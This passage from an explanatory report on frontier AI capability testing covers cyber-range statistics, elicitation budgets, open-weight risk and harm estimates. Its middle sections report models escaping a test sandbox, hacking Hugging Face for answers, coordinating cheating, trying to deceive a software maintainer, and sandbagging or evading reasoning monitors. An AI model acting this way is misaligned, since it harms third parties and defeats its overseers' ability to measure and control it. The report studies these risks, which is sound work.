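| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

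If none of ten runs succeeds, the upper end is the success rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equals 2.5 percent, or about 31 percent. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is 74 percent here rather than the 78 percent given earlier, because the earlier figure put the whole 5 percent allowance for error on one side.

Many comparisons between models are much weaker than they look. Mythos Preview's completions rose from 3 to 6 between April and May, but two equally good versions would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 37 percent of the time. The difference between the newer version's 6 completions and GPT-5.5's 2 isn't statistically significant either.

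A model that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate of nearly one in three. To bring that upper limit below 5 percent, the model would have to fail 72 runs in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, 72 runs would cost about $12,000, a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. The computing time, roughly 1,100 hours, would be a bigger burden, though testers can do many runs at once.

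These intervals reflect only chance variation between runs on the same network. Testers who want to know about "many" hardened systems would learn more from one run on each of 12 networks than from 12 runs on Zero Energy.

### A safeguard that one success would trigger

A 2026 proposal would require a company to add safeguards once the lower end of the confidence interval for a model's success rate on a cyber range was above zero. With exact intervals, a model meets this standard with a single success, however many attempts it makes. One success in 10 attempts gives a lower end of 0.25 percent, and one in 1,000 still gives a lower end slightly above zero.

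One good reason to act on a single success is that an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 10 percent, someone who makes 22 independent attempts has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. The rule is also easy to audit, because an outsider needs to verify only one run.

The difficulty is that the outcome depends heavily on how many attempts the tester makes.

| True success rate | Triggered within 5 attempts | Within 10 | Within 50 |
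|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company that tests a model five times is less likely to trigger the rule than one that tests the same model 50 times, so the rule rewards careless testing. The rule would need to set a minimum number of attempts, and preferably the budget for each.

A rule that triggers safeguards when the interval's lower end is above zero would also have to specify the type of interval. A common textbook approximation is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 10 attempts, its lower end is above zero only with three or more successes. This could matter for GPT-5.5, whose result on The Last Ones is disputed. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts, while gentic.news reports 2. Under the approximation, only 3 successes would trigger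 the safeguards. The exact intervals for the two results are similar, and both would trigger them.

The choice of range matters even more. The rule would have applied to Mythos Preview in April based on The Last Ones, but it would not have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol based on Zero Energy, even though OpenAI already rated that model High. Before adopting the rule, people have to decide which network a model must be unable to break into, and they can't determine that from the statistics.

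### When models went outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained solutions to the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) cites a timeline that includes earlier warnings. Weeks earlier, models in training that had accidentally been given impossible tasks used shared computer systems to coordinate cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models restored their means of communication, which they later used in the break-in. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

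Later that month, AISI had a different kind of incident while comparing two ranges. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of those runs, models acted against real people or organizations without AISI's authorization. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It stresses that the models did not escape, since it had deliberately given them internet access.

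*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

A stolen answer can make a model look better at a task than it is. But a model that breaks into another company to get the answer has shown a more worrying ability than the one the test was meant to measure. If testers mark the run as a failure or discard it as cheating, the score will exclude the strongest evidence they have. They have to examine what the model did in each run, as AISI did with automated scanning and expert review.

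The AISI incident also shows how a faulty test can produce misleading failures. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the model to believe wrongly that it had to break the rules to solve the task. A model that followed the rules and gave up at that point would have scored zero, whether or not it had the skill to solve the task. AISI now checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

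Some of the runs also influenced one another. One model left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later models found and used them. Exact confidence intervals assume independent runs. If one model can help the next, ten successes may be one discovery and nine copies, in which case the calculated interval greatly understates the uncertainty.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing resumed around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after these changes. The new controls make testing safer but can also make it less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, so a model without it may do worse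 in the test than it would if an attacker used it.

### Did any test cover the weaknesses in cryptography?

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They saw no immediate threat to the public and did not identify the algorithms or explain their methods. Three days earlier, Geo News had reported that Anthropic's Claude models had found a new way to attack mathematical problems used in encryption.

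No published threshold test appears to have covered the ability to find a new weakness in a cryptographic algorithm that experts trust. Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but contest designers plant weaknesses in them for players to find. CyberGym and ExploitBench cover errors in software. On Zero Energy, according to Zorz, the models drew on knowledge of cryptography, but using that knowledge to get through a network is a different task.

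The thresholds don't clearly cover such a discovery either. OpenAI's Critical level describes attacks on systems, and a mathematical weakness is not yet an attack, though it could make many attacks possible. Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

An ordinary benchmark could not easily fill this gap, because it needs an answer key and nobody has one for undiscovered weaknesses. Researchers could instead test models on simplified versions of real algorithms that get gradually harder to break. That would show how close a model was to breaking the full versions, but a developer whose model succeeded might have to keep the score secret to avoid revealing which algorithms were at risk.

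## How much do tests understate what a model can do?

AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if a model's score is still rising when a test ends, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete the attack in The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded only failures, even for some models that could finish the attack with a higher limit.

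*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform at its best in a test. It includes deciding how much computing power to allow, building a good *harness* (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts), switching off safeguards, and sometimes training the model further. In hacking tests, poor elicitation can make a very capable model look harmless. There is less evidence in biology, where more computing power may matter much less.

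### Larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported results from hacking tests that gave models far more tokens than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8 percent of its tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so a tester can nearly always find a little more ability by using many more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. On the same curve, reaching 40 percent would take about 180 million tokens.

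AISI also measures the effect by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon on AISI's hacking puzzles from roughly 2 hours to 14. Among models from the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was also about 60 percent steeper with the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A company that tests every new model with the same low limit may underestimate each one by more than the last.

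Low token limits distort results most on long tasks. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any model had needed for each of 289 hacking and software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour needed millions. If the trend holds, a task that takes a week would need billions. A complete cyberattack is a long task, so a test with a low limit is likely to miss the ability that matters most for a cyber threshold.

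Cost is a weak reason to keep token budgets small in puzzle tests. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,600 per model.

### Where more computing helps less

AISI researchers also tried larger token budgets in other fields. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they ran six models from 2025 and 2026 on five tests and allowed them far more tokens than testers normally do.

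| Test | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
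| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Surprisingly, a budget about 600 times the usual one made almost no difference on HealthBench. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A model giving medical advice cannot check its work this way because it cannot try the treatment.

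On AISI's hacking puzzles, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five models tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, and Mythos Preview, the newest. Sonnet 4.5 probably stopped improving because it was stuck, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack.

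A curve that has flattened is better evidence of a limit than a single low score. But it is evidence only for the harness tested, and AISI used one simple harness throughout.

### Better harnesses and more attempts

A new harness can raise a model's score more than any budget can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes a test of exploiting one common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo originally succeeded 5 percent of the time. After other researchers built a better harness, the same model succeeded 71 percent of the time on a single attempt and 100 percent with several.

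That model is old, and people cite the case because the jump was so large. Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might depend less on their harnesses. But in Booz Allen's 2026 test, a better harness let the 15th-ranked model match the leader, which suggests harnesses can still make a large difference.

Testers can also let a model try again. In AISI's study, allowing further answers within the same run raised scores on all five tests, including by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points when AISI told them whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not.

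Another approach is to divide the same total budget among ten separate runs and count a task as solved if any run succeeds. This raised the average success rate on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median, from 50 to 78 percent. The rate rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from separate runs, apparently because they make better use of one long run.

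An attacker benefits from extra attempts only if he can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because he either gets into the system or doesn't. Someone with ten biological plans may not know which is sound, and finding out would take laboratory work. Counting the best of ten attempts is therefore reasonable in a hacking test, but in a written biology test it can make a model look more useful than it is.

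When AISI scored models on their first or last answer instead of their best, scores fell on most tests. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good medical answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another AI model choose the best answer recovered much of the loss on some tests, so an attacker might not always need an answer key.

### The thinner evidence in biology

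AISI has measured the effect of large token budgets on tests of hacking, software, mathematics, general knowledge and medicine, but not biological misuse. HealthBench is the closest substitute, though not a close one. If its pattern holds for written biology questions, a tester who allows a small token budget but several attempts will miss little of what a model can do. Results on biology tasks that involve writing and running code, such as designing proteins, may be more like the hacking results.

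Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a small example of how test software affects biology scores. Anthropic had updated the software that runs VCT, the virology test, so that newer models could use their extended reasoning. After the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59 percent. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful, and chance could explain them. Still, a reader could have drawn opposite conclusions about which model knew more virology, depending on the software.

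The expertise of the person asking the questions may matter more than the budget or the software. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a harmful agent with the model. The fellows found that they had to rely on their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. A panel that asks poor questions can therefore underestimate a model, and may not realize that better questions would have changed the result.

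### Switching off safeguards

Because refusals can hide what a model can do, developers try to test it with the safeguards off. The finished Mythos 5.1 refused enough of Anthropic's tests to lower its scores, so for several of the tests about known biological weapons, Anthropic reported scores from an earlier version trained without refusals.

The earlier version may have been less capable than the finished one, and the finished one may have withheld answers it could have given. Each score is therefore a lower bound on what the finished model can do, and the higher score is the better bound. But someone trying to rule out a threshold wants to know how the finished model would perform if it never refused, and neither score shows that.

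Further training can reveal more of what a model can do, particularly when the training tasks are like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires good examples to train on. Human experts can supply examples only of the kinds of software flaw that have already been discovered, so further training is a better check on whether a model matches existing experts than on whether it surpasses them.

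### What developers disclose

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had published about their elicitation.

| Developer | Tools and repeated attempts | Version of the model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Described for several tests; 30 attempts at each hacking puzzle | Without safeguards; no mention of training for the tested tasks |
| OpenAI | Described for several tests; 12 attempts at each hacking puzzle | Without safeguards; no training for the tested tasks reported |
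| Google DeepMind, Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, xAI, Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores were hard to compare, because Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each puzzle and OpenAI allowed 12. If a model had a 5 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it would have a 79 percent chance of solving it under Anthropic's rules and a 46 percent chance under OpenAI's.

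The newest system cards give more detail but are not always clear. Anthropic says in its September card that people testing Mythos 5.1 in biology generally had extended reasoning, web search and research tools. But it says in one place that it ran all the evaluations on the final model, and in another that several scores came from the earlier version without refusals. The second statement is more specific, so it is probably more accurate.

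OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the card for GPT-6 Astra. On September 22, it corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI does not use HealthBench to decide whether Astra has crossed a threshold, but a similar mistake in a threshold test could affect the rating. Publishing corrections helps outsiders judge how often such mistakes happen.

AISI's time horizons are a good example of how to report a test's limits. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It acknowledged that this limit makes the result understate what the best models can do. In March, AISI found that some organizations reported their limits on tokens, time or cost, but not consistently.

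### Testing a model that others can change

If someone builds a much better harness for a model that only its developer can run, the developer can retest it and tighten its safeguards. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, cannot tighten the safeguards on copies that others have already downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

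A test before an open-weight release therefore has to anticipate what outsiders will do with the model for as long as they keep using it. They may train it further, connect it to new tools, or run it with budgets that were too expensive when it was tested. For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues allow for the possibility that a model will cause more harm if its weights are open than if its developer offers it to the public online.

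OpenAI tried to anticipate such changes in 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but OpenAI found no substantial advance.

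This is a much stronger test than running the model as released, because the testers did some of an attacker's work first. It still shows only what one team achieved with the methods and tools of 2025. The comparison with other open-weight models also doesn't show whether the model crosses a capability threshold, because a model can be dangerous even if its release adds little to what people already have.

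AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made a quicker assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The agencies ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Refusals are unlikely to explain the performance gap between Kimi K3 and the American models used for comparison, because the agencies disabled the American models' safeguards and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

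| | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | Not given in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On average, Kimi K3 got about halfway through The Last Ones, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. By the exact method used earlier, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent. The single success matters because it came only about three months after a closed model first completed the same attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

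The agencies gave Kimi K3 a generous limit of 100 million tokens per run, but they do not report training it further or building a special harness. Their results are good evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models when it came out, but weaker evidence about what people could do with it a year later.

AISI's own comparison has a similar limitation. It found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI says it "likely slightly underestimates" the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. "Slightly" is a guess, because AISI would have had to make that effort to measure the shortfall. The GPT-4 Turbo example shows that a new harness can occasionally change a result completely.

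Low prices make further elicitation more likely. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would not help if the model had almost no chance of completing the attack, but they would help a great deal if outsiders improved its chance to a few percent per attempt.

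### Models that recognize a test

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). For example, it could deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

The possibility of sandbagging makes a failed test even harder to interpret. Running the test more often does not solve the problem, because a model that holds back once may do so every time. Suppose a model can complete an attack half the time when it tries, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is deliberately failing all such tests. If it always tried, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be about 1 in 4,000. The possibility of sandbagging raises that to about 5 percent, and 100 more runs would barely reduce it. The 5 percent is illustrative, and nobody knows the real figure.

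Recent system cards show that models are increasingly aware of being tested, but provide less evidence about how this affects their behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated much more often than earlier models that it was being tested, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behavior. In 43 percent of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a significant choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

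Those percentages come from tests of how the model behaves, such as whether it cooperates with misuse, so they do not show that awareness changed 43 percent of its hacking or biology results. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious even for tests of ability. A model that recognizes a hacking puzzle may try harder because it knows the puzzle has a solution.

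OpenAI reports more direct evidence that models can underperform without detection. GPT-6 Astra could do this when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra tends to underperform on its own. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

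Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging. That is reassuring, but less so than it would be for a model with less control over what appears in its written reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling this, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Deliberate underperformance is probably not the main reason that tests understate what current models can do. Small budgets and poor harnesses have measured effects, sometimes very large, while no published result appears to show a current model spontaneously choosing to fail a threshold test. But developers can fix a small budget by spending more, and they have no equally simple fix for a model that might be holding back. This matters most when a company relies on low scores to conclude that a model is below a threshold, as OpenAI does for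 its Critical level in biology.

### When testers do more than attackers could

Thorough elicitation can also lead evaluators to overestimate what attackers could do. A specialist team with a custom harness, no safeguards, a large budget and immediate feedback may get results that few attackers could match. Its score is weak evidence of what people like the novices in Active Site's trial, many of whom made limited use of their models, would achieve.

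Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers looking for misuse should aim to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government. This standard deliberately allows some overstatement, because a test that only matches the average attacker will miss what the best ones can do. For misuse, testers only have to find what people could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do.

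The right amount of elicitation depends on the threshold. OpenAI's Critical cyber level concerns what a model can do with tools and without human help, so testers should give the model the best tools and a large budget. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons concerns how much a model helps people with basic technical training. A score that depends on expert questions and on picking the best of ten answers could overstate that help.

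AISI's researchers recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets, with the low end indicating what people with few resources could do and the high end what a well-funded group could do. This is more informative than a single score, but the difference between the two groups may not last, because computing gets cheaper and, once someone publishes an excellent harness, an ordinary attacker can simply download it.

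## How much harm would a given test result mean?

Even if testers knew exactly what a model could do, they would not know how much damage people would cause with it. Expected harm is *N* × *P* × *h*: the number of attempts in a year, the chance that each one succeeds, and the damage when it does. AI's contribution is the difference between that product with AI and without it:

added harm = (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

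The 1 marks the world with the model and the 0 the world without AI. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 100 times a year, succeed 1 percent of the time, and take $10 million per success. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 2 percent, the expected loss rises by $20 million to $30 million. More attempts alone would have added $5 million, and a higher success rate alone $10 million. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the two because the number of attempts is multiplied by the success rate.

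Most tests of a model provide evidence only about *P*, and few people have tried to estimate the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research that gives explicit risk estimates for frontier AI.

### Does help with the easy stages matter?

As in a cyber range, the chance of completing a real attack with several stages is the product of the chances at each stage.

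| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Chance of completing all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| AI makes stage 1 certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| AI doubles the chance at stage 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| AI makes stages 1 and 2 certain | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A common argument is that AI's help with the easy stages does not matter because attackers will still fail at the hard ones. Anterola and colleagues argue more cautiously that, in biology, large gains at the early stages may not meaningfully change the risk unless the later stages also get easier.

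The strong version of this argument is wrong. In the example, making the easiest stage certain doubles the overall chance, just as doubling the chance at the hardest stage would. The overall chance can never exceed the chance at the weakest stage, but here that limit is 10 percent, ten times the starting overall chance.

Easy stages do have less room for improvement. If people already pass a stage half the time, help can at most double their success rate, and if they pass it 95 percent of the time, help can raise that rate by only about 5 percent. Help with easy stages also makes no difference to the outcome if some later stage is impossible.

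People who pass the first stage only because of AI may also be worse at the later stages. Suppose 1,000 people try. Without AI, 500 pass the first stage, 100 pass the second, and 10 finish. With AI, all 1,000 pass the first stage. If the extra 500 are as able as the others, 10 more people finish. If they are half as likely to pass each later stage, only two or three more finish, and the total rises by about 25 percent instead of 100.

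Alternative routes have the opposite effect. If an attacker can try two independent routes through the hardest stage, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of passing it is 19 percent. A model could nearly double the overall risk by pointing out the second route, without making either route easier. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a stage as a single obstacle understates the risk.

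### A calculation for cybercrime

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimated how much cybercrime a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if its developer offered it to everyone online. Their central figure was about $68 billion a year.

They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treated the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from simple phishing to strategic attacks by states, then chose values for how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those attempts would succeed.

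This calculation uses a test result in only one place. For attacks by organized criminals on larger companies, Anterola and colleagues set the success rate equal to the share of runs in which a model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

| Result on The Last Ones | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview in May) | $67.9 billion |

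By this calculation, a model that never completes the range still adds about $50 billion of harm a year. Nearly all of that comes from high-volume crimes by less skilled attackers, which make up 73 percent of the total for Mythos Preview. That share depends on the values Anterola and colleagues chose for each kind of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion. Most of the estimate therefore depends on guesses about ordinary fraud, and the test result changes it by only about a third.

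Even the success rate is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied expert estimates for each stage of such an attack and got 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the 60 percent from the range. They call the conflict an open question. Using the lower rate would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

Other choices in the calculation could make its estimate much too low. It counts only the extra attempts that AI brings and leaves out any improvement in what existing criminals already do. If all but the most sophisticated existing criminals succeeded as often as the calculation assumes for the new attempts, the added harm would be about $164 billion. Attacks that run without human help could also raise the number of attempts far beyond what the number of criminals would suggest.

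### Which conclusions survive

The only strong claim Anterola and colleagues make about the amount of harm is that offering such a model to the public would add more than $1 billion a year. This holds across the whole interval for the baseline, since even a baseline of $100 billion gives $13.6 billion of added harm.

One reason it holds so easily is that $1 billion is a low threshold, equal to 0.2 percent of the central baseline. Anything that made cybercrime slightly more productive would exceed it, including a model that failed every run on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues took the figure from California's SB-53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Their total is a yearly sum of mostly small crimes, so exceeding $1 billion does not mean any one attack would be catastrophic.

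The claim also covers only the harm that attackers add. The central estimate assumes no benefit to defenders, although a model that can find flaws can also help people fix them. Anterola and colleagues tested this assumption by supposing that AI defenses cancel some of the added crime by less skilled attackers. If defenses cancel three-quarters of it, the estimated harm falls to $30.7 billion. If they cancel all of it, about $18 billion remains.

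But defenders could also use AI to prevent crimes that would have happened anyway. Preventing 14 percent of the $500 billion baseline would offset the $68 billion. Nobody has shown that AI prevents that much, but the calculation doesn't rule it out, so it doesn't establish that releasing the model would cause net harm.

### How a model's release changes the harm

How much damage a model could do depends heavily on who can use it. To account for this, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm under unrestricted online access by a factor that depends on how the model is released.

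| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range across the baseline interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

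The order of the rows is believable, since each step down the table makes misuse harder, but the sizes of the steps are guesses. Anterola and colleagues assume that open weights double the harm and that filters remove roughly half of it. Moving from filters to vetting cuts the harm more than a hundredfold, because they assume that vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled criminals but only about 91 percent of the most capable attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

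To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what unrestricted access allows. If its vetting let through 2 percent of the potential harm, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion. A developer could check whether it meets this target by measuring how often false identities pass its checks, how often people get around its filters, and how often they take over approved accounts. Anterola and colleagues say some of these measurements may not be publicly available.

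### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Experts could replace some of these guesses with more careful estimates. Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere first tried this on a small scale, in work they describe as preliminary. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) links scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, to the chance of success at one step of an attack.

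*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to nine complete attack scenarios. Experts assumed that attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task, and estimated how many attackers there would be, how often they would try, how likely each step would be to succeed, and how much damage would follow. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements and revised their answers.

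Collecting these estimates takes a lot of experts' time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five fictional experts, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

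In seven of the nine scenarios, the resulting risk models estimated that the best AI of the time increased total risk. Neither low-skilled nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot go above 1. Claude generally predicted less risk than the human experts and was more certain of its answers, but even agreement with nine people would not have shown that its predictions were correct.

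The experts also disagreed more about the effects of models that could solve harder tasks. In 2025, the best model solved 55 percent of Cybench, and Murray and colleagues treated a model that could solve every task as a future case. A model can now solve every Cybench task, so the estimates that apply today are the ones on which the experts agreed least.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They argue that publishing numbers is still useful because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason to do this work, but treating the average of nine people's guesses as a measurement would be a mistake.

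The experts' answers also influenced the July calculation. Anterola and colleagues took the stage probabilities behind their 8.4 percent figure from the ransomware scenario in the report that Barrett and colleagues also cite. They applied those probabilities to a different kind of attack, which may explain part of the conflict with the range result.

### Why there is no comparable figure for biology

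In cybersecurity, researchers can compare experts' estimates with records of breaches, insurance claims and surveys of victims, but in biology there are almost no past attacks to use for comparison. Anterola and colleagues found that none of the three terms in the formula could be observed, because sophisticated attempts are extremely rare, nobody has observed a complete success of the kind they model, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. They therefore gave no estimate of expected harm.

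A long period without attacks doesn't establish how likely one is. If no attack of a certain kind had happened in 50 years, the chance of one in any given year could still be as high as about 6 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. The risk could therefore be anything from negligible to one of the most serious that governments face, and the record doesn't show how AI would change it.

Experts can still estimate catastrophic risk, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites researchers who have done so using hypothetical benchmark results and trials. But nobody can find out which experts make accurate estimates. The forecasters who predicted the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2 percent. If that were the true chance every year, such an outbreak would happen about once in 500 years, so its absence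 in 2028 would be almost no evidence that the forecasters were right.

Surveys also leave the size of the added risk unclear. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and 70 percent believe AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey shows that concern is widespread, but "meaningfully" could mean a rise of 10 percent or 1,000 percent.

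Trials and laboratory tests can still measure how much AI helps with particular stages. Existing benchmarks concentrate on the early stages. Anterola and colleagues found no published set of expert estimates that covers every stage, gives its baseline, and is accepted by several companies. Such estimates would make experts' reasoning easier to examine, but nobody could confirm the final number without attacks to compare it with.

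### Trials with human hackers

For cyberattacks, researchers can directly test how much AI improves people's chances of success. They have published surprisingly few such trials, and the two most recent have conflicting results.

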